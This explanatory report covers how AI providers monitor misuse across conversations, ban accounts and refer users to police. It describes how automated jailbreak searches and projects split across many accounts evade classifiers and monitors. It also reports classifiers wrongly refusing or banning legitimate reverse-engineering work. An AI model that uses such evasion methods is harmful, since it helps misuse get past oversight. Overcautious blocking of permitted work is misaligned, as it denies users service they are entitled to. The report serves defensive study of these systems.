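Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) express the difference in symbols in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. An ordinary classifier's decision, C(*x*), depends only on the message *x* and any part of the conversation the provider sends with it. In cross-conversation monitoring, the decision, C(*x*, *S*), also depends on *S*, a record of earlier messages. The record starts empty, and the provider updates it after every message. It can be anything from a count of flags to the full text of every conversation. Researchers call a defence that keeps such a record "stateful".

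The record makes repeated tries much less useful. Suppose each version of a request has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. A hundred independent tries would give the user a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider recognises after five tries that the messages belong together and blocks the rest, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%.

The record may be the only evidence of a split project. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls a case "direct harm" when at least one message carries out a harmful purpose by itself. A better C(*x*) can catch more of these cases, but it does little to catch the split requests described earlier, in which every message is acceptable alone. According to the benchmark, an AI agent working through a split project also typically does smaller harmful things, such as obtaining login details, several steps before the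 end. A monitor that keeps a record therefore has some chance of recognising the project before the user has all the pieces.

Automated search for jailbreaks is the other reason to keep a record. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks for classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, using hundreds of thousands of queries. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such attacks, and recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Its test accounts were exempt from bans, and it says ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after repeated flags. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures.

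### Counting flags and summarising accounts

The simplest record is a count of how often the classifier has flagged each account. It takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier is already running, and it works well against someone who keeps sending blunt requests.

The flag count is misleading for specialists. Suppose a service wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary messages but 5% of those about microbiology. Over 2,000 messages, a typical user would get one flag on average and a microbiologist about 100. An attacker who had split a project carefully might get none, and can also keep each count low by using several accounts.

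Anthropic faced a related problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and no one can tell which from a single click. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how the company dealt with this. A model first summarizes each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens that cover what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, grading the possible harm and citing particular exchanges. A reviewer who thinks the report describes a violation reads those exchanges and a random sample of others before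 deciding.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the short summaries with the originals. They judged that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and that 98% were complete enough. Reviewers still need to check the originals because about 4% of summaries are unreliable. The reports on whole accounts were harder to score because they contain more inference.

Summaries can also reveal harms nobody listed in advance. The computer-use monitor flagged attempts to buy components and chemical ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions did not cover explosives. A count of flags would have missed these attempts unless someone had already trained a classifier on explosives. However, a summary of one account won't reveal a project divided among ten accounts.

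### Grouping messages from different accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor for that case. It runs while people are using the service and can refuse a request because of what other accounts have sent.

An ordinary classifier first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The monitor already holds groups of earlier requests, each with a centre *c*, and it looks for the group that gives the highest value of

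*e* · *c*,

where *e* is the new embedding. If even the highest value is below a set threshold, the request starts a new group. Otherwise it joins the closest one and the centre shifts slightly.

The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests in each group and adds up the highest scores. Suppose five accounts each send a request that scores 0.5. Each request alone might not be suspicious enough to stop, but their total of 2.5 could trigger a closer look. A language model then reads the stored requests alongside the newest one and decides whether to allow the newest. Comparing a request with a limited number of group centres is far quicker than comparing it with every earlier message, and about 99% of the traffic had almost no added delay.

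To test the monitor, the researchers wrote software that spread difficult hacking exercises across many accounts. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. The researchers then hid the attacks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
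|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison is fair, and a provider could use a stronger model. But an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have finished much of the work by then.

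The rates probably wouldn't hold on a large service. A service that refused 1.47% of harmless conversations would wrongly refuse nearly 1.5 million of every 100 million. Harmful conversations would also be much rarer than one in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of grouping shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. It caught them because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt, even when they changed accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping detection fairly early. Public users also reuse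 prompts heavily, as the WildChat logs showed.

In the exercise, ambiguous requests also stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false positives for harmless users. The researchers then changed the monitor to remove duplicates and pass on only the most suspicious examples. They say the monitor helps with distributed misuse but doesn't solve it, since someone who works hard enough to hide a task can still complete part of it.

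*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that detectors checking one prompt at a time missed split requests, and that monitoring a user's stream of queries showed promise.

### Clio's grouped summaries

Anthropic's Clio system also groups conversations, but it produces reports for staff to study and doesn't block anything. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (*Clio*, 2024) designed it to show how people use Claude without anyone having to read the conversations. A model identifies the topic of each conversation, and the system groups similar topics. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to more specific topics.

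Private details could survive any one of these steps, so Clio removes them repeatedly. The model leaves them out when it notes the topic and again when it summarises the group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model deletes any summary that still contains private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. In another test, Clio correctly categorised 94% of 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

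Anthropic drops some of these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. "Privacy-preserving" therefore describes the research version much better than the safety version, though even the safety version lets staff narrow down which conversations to read.

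Clio found a network of accounts that were all generating search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination did, and the company removed the accounts. Clio also found many accounts using the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Some of these attempts differed enough in format that a search for matching text would miss them, but Clio grouped them because it compares meanings.

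Grouping conversations can also help a provider find its classifiers' mistakes. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged conversations in that group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people seeking advice on their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

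Tamkin and colleagues don't allow automatic penalties based on Clio's groups alone, since a suspicious group may include innocent people. They also warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, which is a serious limitation where weapons are concerned. Clio could find a jailbreak that many people are copying, but a lone user's attempt to make a toxin probably wouldn't form a group. A summary of that user's account would be more likely to reveal it.

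### Grouping against automated search

Sabolić and colleagues tested whether grouping similar messages would stop software that keeps rewriting a prompt until it gets through. They used 35 harmful requests, on subjects including weapons and cybercrime, and two published automated attacks. One attack could send up to 250,000 messages per request and the other up to 9,600. In the defence, based on Brown and colleagues' design, a second model judged similar messages together once five had formed a group. If it found the group harmful, the defence blocked any later message that joined it.

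| Automated attack | Success against single-message classifier | Success with group judgement added |
|---|---|---|
| Larger message budget | 77% | 0% |
| Smaller message budget | 80% | 9% |

Both attacks depend on learning from the messages that get through. Once the defence blocked the group, the attacks received only refusals and had nothing left to learn from. An attack counted as successful if a harmful request got past the classifier, and nobody checked whether a chatbot would have answered it.

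Attacks that the researchers adapted to the defence still succeeded.

The defender in this study had no account information. A real provider would know which account sent each message, and often how the user paid or connected. Anthropic used such evidence when it traced a reseller's logins to infrastructure shared with banned accounts. A provider could also close accounts during the search, which the next section covers. Account information isn't decisive, because an attacker can spread messages over many accounts, but each new account takes some effort and may leave traces. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on message text alone, but it didn't test the adapted attacks against a provider that combined the text with account records.

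With no attack under way, the defence that judged messages in groups blocked 3.5% of harmless messages, ten times the 0.35% that the single-message classifier blocked. Someone who sent 20 messages a day would, on average, be wrongly blocked once every day or two instead of once every two weeks. Sabolić and colleagues used public chat logs, which may not resemble a provider's traffic. They also used general-purpose models with written instructions, and classifiers trained for the job might make fewer mistakes.

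Some of these errors come from blocking whole groups. A class of chemistry students may all ask about the same reaction in the week they study it, and if an attacker's messages are grouped with theirs, the students could lose access to the subject. Brown and colleagues' monitor does less damage here because it decides on the newest request rather than the whole group. A provider could go further and treat a suspicious group only as a reason to check its members' messages more carefully. That would spare most of the students, but it would also give the attacker more tries.

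### How long providers keep messages

A provider can't compare a message with earlier ones it has deleted. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Some business customers had "zero data retention", under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or answers. The new rule required them to let Anthropic keep both for 30 days if they used Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of similar ability. Without these records, Anthropic says, it might miss a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt.

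The table gives the periods that OpenAI and Anthropic published, along with those in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the new rule.

| Messages | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | Content normally left out of these logs |
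| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, default | At least 30 days |
| Consumer Claude chats flagged as violations | Up to 2 years, and the safety scores for up to 7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions to their zero-retention rules. OpenAI can withdraw the option for a particular model and customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Anthropic has temporarily let eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

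A 30-day record is long enough to catch automated search, which sends its messages quickly, but it is less useful against a patient user. If someone asked one question a week for six months, the record would never hold more than five of the 26 questions at once. Keeping flagged messages for longer helps only if the classifier flagged some of those questions.

### The privacy argument

The argument against cross-conversation monitoring is that the provider must keep and search everyone's conversations, including what they say about their illnesses, marriages and employers' plans, to find a very small number of attackers. Staff could abuse their access, and thieves could steal the records. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could threaten civil liberties in the wrong hands, and that users may find it invasive. Summarizing the conversations doesn't remove the risk, and *CLIOPATRA*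 (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

Regulated businesses have a more specific objection. A law firm may not be allowed to show privileged documents to an AI company's reviewers, however trustworthy the reviewers are. Banks told Anthropic that each additional company holding their data means new contracts, audits and notices to customers.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises the possibility of government access, noting that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order. That order is about companies voluntarily sharing models with the government before release, so the match is weak evidence of any plan to share conversations. But companies sometimes have to keep records for legal reasons, and a government can only demand conversations that still exist.

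The providers reply that monitoring doesn't require people to read much. Anthropic says none of its staff can read the retained business conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records every access in a log they can't alter. The company also argues that monitoring across sessions benefits businesses because it can reveal that someone has stolen their login details.

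Both companies have since offered businesses a way to keep the records themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of messages for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees.

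OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, compares related interactions. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected violation but can't read the messages. Customers can choose to share them if they appeal.

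This answers much of a bank's concern about confidentiality. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, or is a reseller with little interest in finding out who its users are. Alerting only such a customer may achieve nothing, so the provider needs at least the limited signal that OpenAI receives. Separate storage could also make it harder to link the parts of a project spread over accounts at several companies. Providers can reduce these risks by offering the arrangement only to organisations they have checked.

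Neither scheme applies to personal accounts. Their main protection against unnecessary reading is the provider's own rules on who may open a conversation and how soon the provider deletes the rest.

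## Warning, suspending and banning accounts

Monitoring may show that a user has repeatedly asked for the same prohibited information. If the provider only blocks the answers, the user can keep trying. Acting on the account limits the number of attempts, but it also makes mistakes more serious, because someone wrongly banned can lose a paid service and everything they had stored in it.

### From flag to appeal

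OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence, gives the fullest public description of the process. Automated systems look for possible violations using classifiers, blocklists, models that reason about what a user is doing, and hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with known illegal ones. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour, which may show, for example, that someone asking about a poison has spent the week planning a detective novel. The reviewers can find a violation, pass the case on for closer examination, or dismiss it.

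If the reviewers find an offence that deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company considers the law, how serious the violation was and whether the user has done it before when choosing a measure. It commits to less human review than the post on violence does, saying only that staff "may" review flagged content, so a person may not check every ban.

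Users normally learn of the decision by email. On its help page, OpenAI tells them to check that email for the reason and a link to appeal. It reverses its decision if an appeal succeeds, and it may act against people who misuse the complaints process. Anthropic's help page has banned users appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Users banned by Anthropic can still delete the account or export their data, although the company may limit the export depending on what they did.

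### Choosing a measure

A warning suits the many people who try jailbreaks for fun. They face no further penalty if they stop, and a mistaken warning does little harm. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the reasons for a warning, and says that further violations can lead to account closure. However, a serious attacker who gets a warning learns that the provider has noticed, perhaps while investigators are still looking for the rest of the group.

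The provider can instead give the user a weaker model or restrict one subject. When a classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, flags a cybersecurity request to a Fable model or Opus 5.5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it and handles the rest of the session unless the user switches back (Cornelißen, *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, 2026). This switch applies to a session, whereas the stricter version of Astra described earlier applies to users OpenAI has flagged as higher risk. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to make ChatGPT more cautious with information that could be misused if the user's recent chats show warning signs of violence.

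Restrictions leave the rest of the service working, so a provider can reasonably impose them on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. A novelist will probably never notice losing access to advanced virology, but a security researcher who loses access to cybersecurity help may lose the only part of the service they were paying for.

Temporarily suspending an account gives a reviewer time to look at the case before the user can do anything more. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A pause may be enough to stop someone who is angry that day. It also interrupts automated searches for jailbreaks, but a patient attacker can wait for it to end.

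Unlike a suspension, a permanent ban doesn't expire. It cuts off harmless-looking answers as well as dangerous ones, which makes it particularly useful against someone who has split a project into acceptable questions that a stricter model might still answer. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to permanent closure. After a ban, the provider can no longer see what the user is doing, and the user may go to a competitor.

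### The arithmetic of a ban

Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and a 30% chance of a flag, but never both, and the third flag ends the account. The other 69% of tries have no effect, so the calculation can ignore them. Of the tries that matter, 30 in 31 end in a flag. The user fails only if three flags arrive before the first success, so the chance of succeeding before the ban is

1 − (0.30 / 0.31)^3 ≈ 9%.

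The account lasts about ten tries on average. Without a ban, 100 tries would give the user a 63% chance, as calculated earlier.

If the same person uses five accounts in turn, the chance rises to 1 − (0.30 / 0.31)^15, or about 39%. The table also shows two stricter policies. In the last column, the provider responds to the first flag by switching the user to a model on which each try has an assumed 0.1% chance of success.

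| Accounts used in turn | Ban at third flag | Ban at first flag | Stricter model after first flag, ban at third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3% | 4% |
| 5 | 39% | 15% | 18% |
| 20 | 86% | 48% | 55% |

Banning at the first flag works best against attackers, but it would also close legitimate users' accounts. At the wrongful flag rates used earlier, an ordinary user who sends 20 messages a day would lose their account after about 100 days on average, and a microbiologist after about one day. Even with a three-flag limit, the microbiologist would keep the account for only about three days. Changing the model after the first flag gives most of the same protection without closing anyone's account sooner. The provider still needs to let old flags expire and have someone check the account before banning it.

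A ban is much less effective if the user can return. If a banned user can open another account half the time, their overall chance of success is about 17%, not much more than with one account. The chance rises to about 51% if they can do so nine times in ten, and if they can always return, they will eventually succeed. A provider therefore gains a lot from recognising even half of the people who come back.

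These figures are for a single answer, and a weapons project might need many. They also don't account for what each side learns. The user may find out what works, while the provider collects more evidence with each account.

### Keeping banned users out

The user in the Tumbler Ridge case, discussed in the next section, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. OpenAI says it may extend a ban to a user's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. When it broke up a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it banned accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

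Requiring a phone number or payment card makes each new account more expensive and gives the provider something to compare with its records of banned users. It also turns away people who have no card or share a phone, and a provider that wants a free service open to everyone can't require payment.

Providers can also look for accounts that share payment details, a device or a network connection, but families, laboratories and offices share these too. Most of the accounts Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team, for instance, had done only ordinary freelance work. A link to a banned account justifies a closer look, but is weak grounds for another ban without other evidence.

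Identity documents are harder to replace than phone numbers. Anthropic planned to require identity checks on some personal Claude accounts from 8 July 2026, after a limited trial that began in April. According to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), an outside service called Persona asks for photo identification and a selfie when Anthropic suspects abuse or an underage user. The requirement doesn't apply to corporate customers or people using the API, which lets other software send messages to the model. OpenAI also requires identity or age checks for some accounts and may disable an account until the user completes them.

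Identity checks require someone to handle users' passports and selfies, which are attractive to thieves. Some people lack suitable documents, and others have good reasons not to give their name to an AI company, such as living under a government that persecutes its critics. The checks also work better for recognising people the provider has already banned than for spotting new attackers, whose documents may be genuine.

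### Business customers and stolen keys

Many people use a model through another company's app. The provider receives the messages but may not know who wrote them, and its contract is with that company. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on how much prohibited activity it finds across each customer's whole account.

Suppose a business has 100,000 users who send a million messages a month, and the provider wrongly flags 0.05% of those messages, or about 500. One attacker who adds 100 genuine flags would be hard to notice in the total. If the business attached a scrambled user identifier to each message, the attacker's 100 flags would stand out, because the average user would have only 0.005 false flags. The provider could then ask the business to remove that one user without affecting the other 99,999.

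Without such identifiers, the whole business can lose access because of its users. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a British developer suspected that OpenAI had closed his account because people in restricted countries were using his apps. He said he couldn't control where all his users were. OpenAI suggests that developers use its moderation tool to find prohibited content, but the tool doesn't show where users are.

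Large customers also bring in money. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This gives the company a financial reason to be lenient, though the figure doesn't measure dangerous use, because the rules cover far more than weapons.

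An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who steals one can send messages to the chatbot from the owner's account. Anthropic's report on misuse describes an attacker, suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters group, who used a stolen key for about three weeks against targets that included a French retail chain. An identity check on the account wouldn't have stopped the attacker, because the real owner would have passed it.

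When someone misuses a stolen API key, banning its owner would punish a victim. The provider should instead cancel the key, tell the owner and keep the records so that investigators can look for the thief elsewhere. On its help page, OpenAI treats suspected unauthorised access separately from safety suspensions and tells users to replace exposed keys.

### Verified access

Stricter defaults are easier to justify if people with a legitimate need can get the blocked help another way. Under verified access, a user applies and proves who they are with evidence the provider can check, instead of just claiming in the chat to be a toxicologist. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this. OpenAI may also invite a flagged user to apply, which is sensible if the user turns out to be a scientist.

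Even an imperfect check can greatly reduce the share of people who mean harm. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a sensitive virology question means harm and the rest are genuine researchers. If 90% of the researchers pass the check but only 2% of those who mean harm do, then about one in 450,000 of the people who pass means harm. The provider can then answer far more questions without taking on more risk.

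The few dangerous people who pass verification are likely to be the most capable. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he could easily have proved where he worked. Providers should therefore still monitor verified users and limit their access to the subject they work on. They should also give access only to named people and end it when those people leave, because a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

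Vetting organisations probably works better for biology than for cybersecurity. People who grow dangerous pathogens usually work at an institution that already supervises them, while many good security researchers work alone. A provider could consider a researcher's record of reporting flaws to the companies affected, but that record can mislead. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

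A provider could also offer a lower level of access to individuals who prove their identity. Anthropic may ask for verification when a user tries to use "certain capabilities", according to the copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. An identity check gives people more to lose if they misuse the access, though it doesn't show that they are competent researchers.

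### How many accounts providers ban

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures in the table come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
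| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the latest period, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The company may have banned more people by mistake, or become more lenient in reviewing appeals.

Anthropic doesn't break down the counts by reason, so they don't show how many bans involved jailbreaks or weapons. They also include bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from unsupported countries. The two editions from 2025 mention only the usage policy as grounds for action, while those from 2026 add the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Part of the increase may therefore come from a wider definition or from a campaign against resellers.

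Anthropic also doesn't publish how many people it warned or suspended, how many of the banned accounts belonged to the same people, how long appeals took, or how many bans were reviewed by a person. It banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Reviewing each one for three minutes would have taken 570,000 hours over the six months, so software probably decided most of the bans.

The share of successful appeals doesn't reliably show how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of bans were appealed. If the other bans had been wrong as often, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true figure is probably much lower, since spammers and people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. But it could easily exceed the 42,000 bans overturned on appeal, because some innocent people give up or never see the notice.

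OpenAI's page on content moderation gives no counts of bans or appeals, but the company's report for 2024 under EU rules covers accounts it closed over prohibited content. According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be more useful than Anthropic's table if it separated bans by reason and by whether a person had reviewed them.

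### The reverse-engineering bans

In October 2026 OpenAI banned several people who said they had only been studying their own devices. They were using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. A new program called Reverse Engineer Anything had made this much easier, and people used it to remove ads from smart TVs and revive gadgets their makers had abandoned. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) dates the first reported ban to 12 October, when a user said they had lost a four-year-old account after trying the program.

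In the best-documented case, a security researcher known as log4j announced on 23 October that OpenAI had closed their account for "cyber abuse", at a cost of about $500. They had recently published their work on a Samsung television, and said they had never used OpenAI's models to look for or exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听*. OpenAI didn't mention reverse engineering in the apology or say whether the rules had changed.

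By then an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, had publicly answered the complaints, writing on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that Codex users were free to reverse engineer things, and that a fix was coming. Puri (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, also reports that OpenAI called the blocks accidental. A week after Gogineni's post, another developer reported getting a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts it wrongly closed.

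Anthropic's classifiers flagged the same kind of work, but its users complained of refusals and weaker answers, and VPNLab.io found no reports of bans. These users could still use their accounts for other things. A provider that expects its classifier to make many mistakes in a subject should prefer restrictions and leave bans to human reviewers.

Some researchers are moving to models they can run themselves. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, thinks the future of this work is in local and open-weight AI. Matt Brown, a penetration tester, has been buying hardware to run such models because he thinks the big companies' rules change without warning. Researchers who switch give up access to the strongest models, and providers lose customers who might have found flaws before criminals did.

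### How much to tell a banned user

Log4j's notice at least included a category, but other notices have been less specific. In *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a user quotes a notice that mentions only activity "not permitted under our policies". It arrived shortly after an identity-check page crashed, and the user assumed the crash was to blame. In another forum post, *Account Deactivated*, a user describes appealing in 2026. OpenAI replied that it was upholding its decision to issue a warning, although the account was closed, and that no further appeals were possible. Both posts give only the user's side, and either user may have broken a rule they don't mention.

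Software errors can also close accounts whose owners did nothing to provoke a flag. *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users* describes one such case, in which OpenAI expected to restore the accounts automatically. Defending their conduct won't help these users, who need the provider to check its own records.

Providers have reason to say little about why they acted against an account, because an explanation can help attackers. If a notice identified the message that triggered a ban, the user would know what to disguise next time. Detailed notices would also give automated searches for jailbreaks more feedback to learn from. An explanation could even reveal that the provider is investigating other members of a group.

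The risk of helping attackers evade the classifier is a good reason to withhold scores, thresholds and the exact message, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rule. An attacker who has spent a week asking about nerve agents already knows which rule they broke, while an innocent user often doesn't and can't write a useful appeal without knowing. A notice could name the rule, give the approximate dates and state whether a person had reviewed the case, without revealing much about how the classifier works. A reviewer who hadn't made the original decision could then compare the user's explanation with the full record.

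## Deciding when to tell the police and others

Banning a user doesn't stop them from carrying out what they were planning. A provider that closes an account over weapons or violence therefore still has to decide whether to refer the user to the police, warn other AI companies or publish a report on the case.

After banning a user, providers usually do nothing more. OpenAI says most of its bans, including those for violence, stay between the company and the user. That is reasonable for someone who asked about nerve agents as a game, since the police could do little with the information. Referring a user to the police makes more sense when somebody may get hurt and the police could prevent it. Warning other companies is most useful against organised groups that move from one service to another, and a public report can help outsiders recognise the same scheme.

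The provider can sometimes contact someone closer to the user. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it was also preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. These measures suit a user who is in danger, but they are riskier when the user is threatening other people, because relatives may be the intended victims.

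### Referral tests and published numbers

OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Staff investigate serious-looking cases further, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI can refer a user even if they haven't mentioned a target, a method or a date.

Anthropic has published a test for responding to emergency requests from the police, as opposed to referring a user on its own initiative. It may disclose the user's data if it believes this is necessary to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also let the company disclose data to protect anyone's health and safety. Google's long-standing policy on government requests similarly lets it disclose information if it reasonably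 believes that doing so could prevent death or serious physical harm. Clauses like these permit a referral but don't specify when reviewers should make one.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also didn't say which countries' police received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests, so the total can't show whether the test is too strict or too loose. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, so the company now seems to contact the police about dangerous users much more often than the police contact it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives no count of referrals over violence.

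OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

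The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today, describes what may be the same case. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office, and its officers checked that the woman was safe. She had kept many of the threats he had sent her directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats, and received eight years' probation.

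The Florida case is better evidence that referrals can work, because the police could compare what the man told ChatGPT with what he had sent the woman. In both cases, though, investigators reportedly received only the user's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without both, it is hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, or whether the two were writing a story together. The farmer's lawyer has already objected to the omission. A provider can avoid that dispute by sending both sides of the relevant exchanges.

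### Tumbler Ridge

In the best-known case of a provider deciding not to refer a user, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees read the conversations, according to The Next Web (2026), and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the case didn't meet its threshold, which at the time was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI closed the account and told no one. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed these events, which The Wall Street Journal first reported.

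On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school, before killing herself. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that around two dozen others were injured.

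After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, and it gave the details to investigators. The company's existing system for recognising banned users who came back had missed her. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed OpenAI contacted the force after the shooting.

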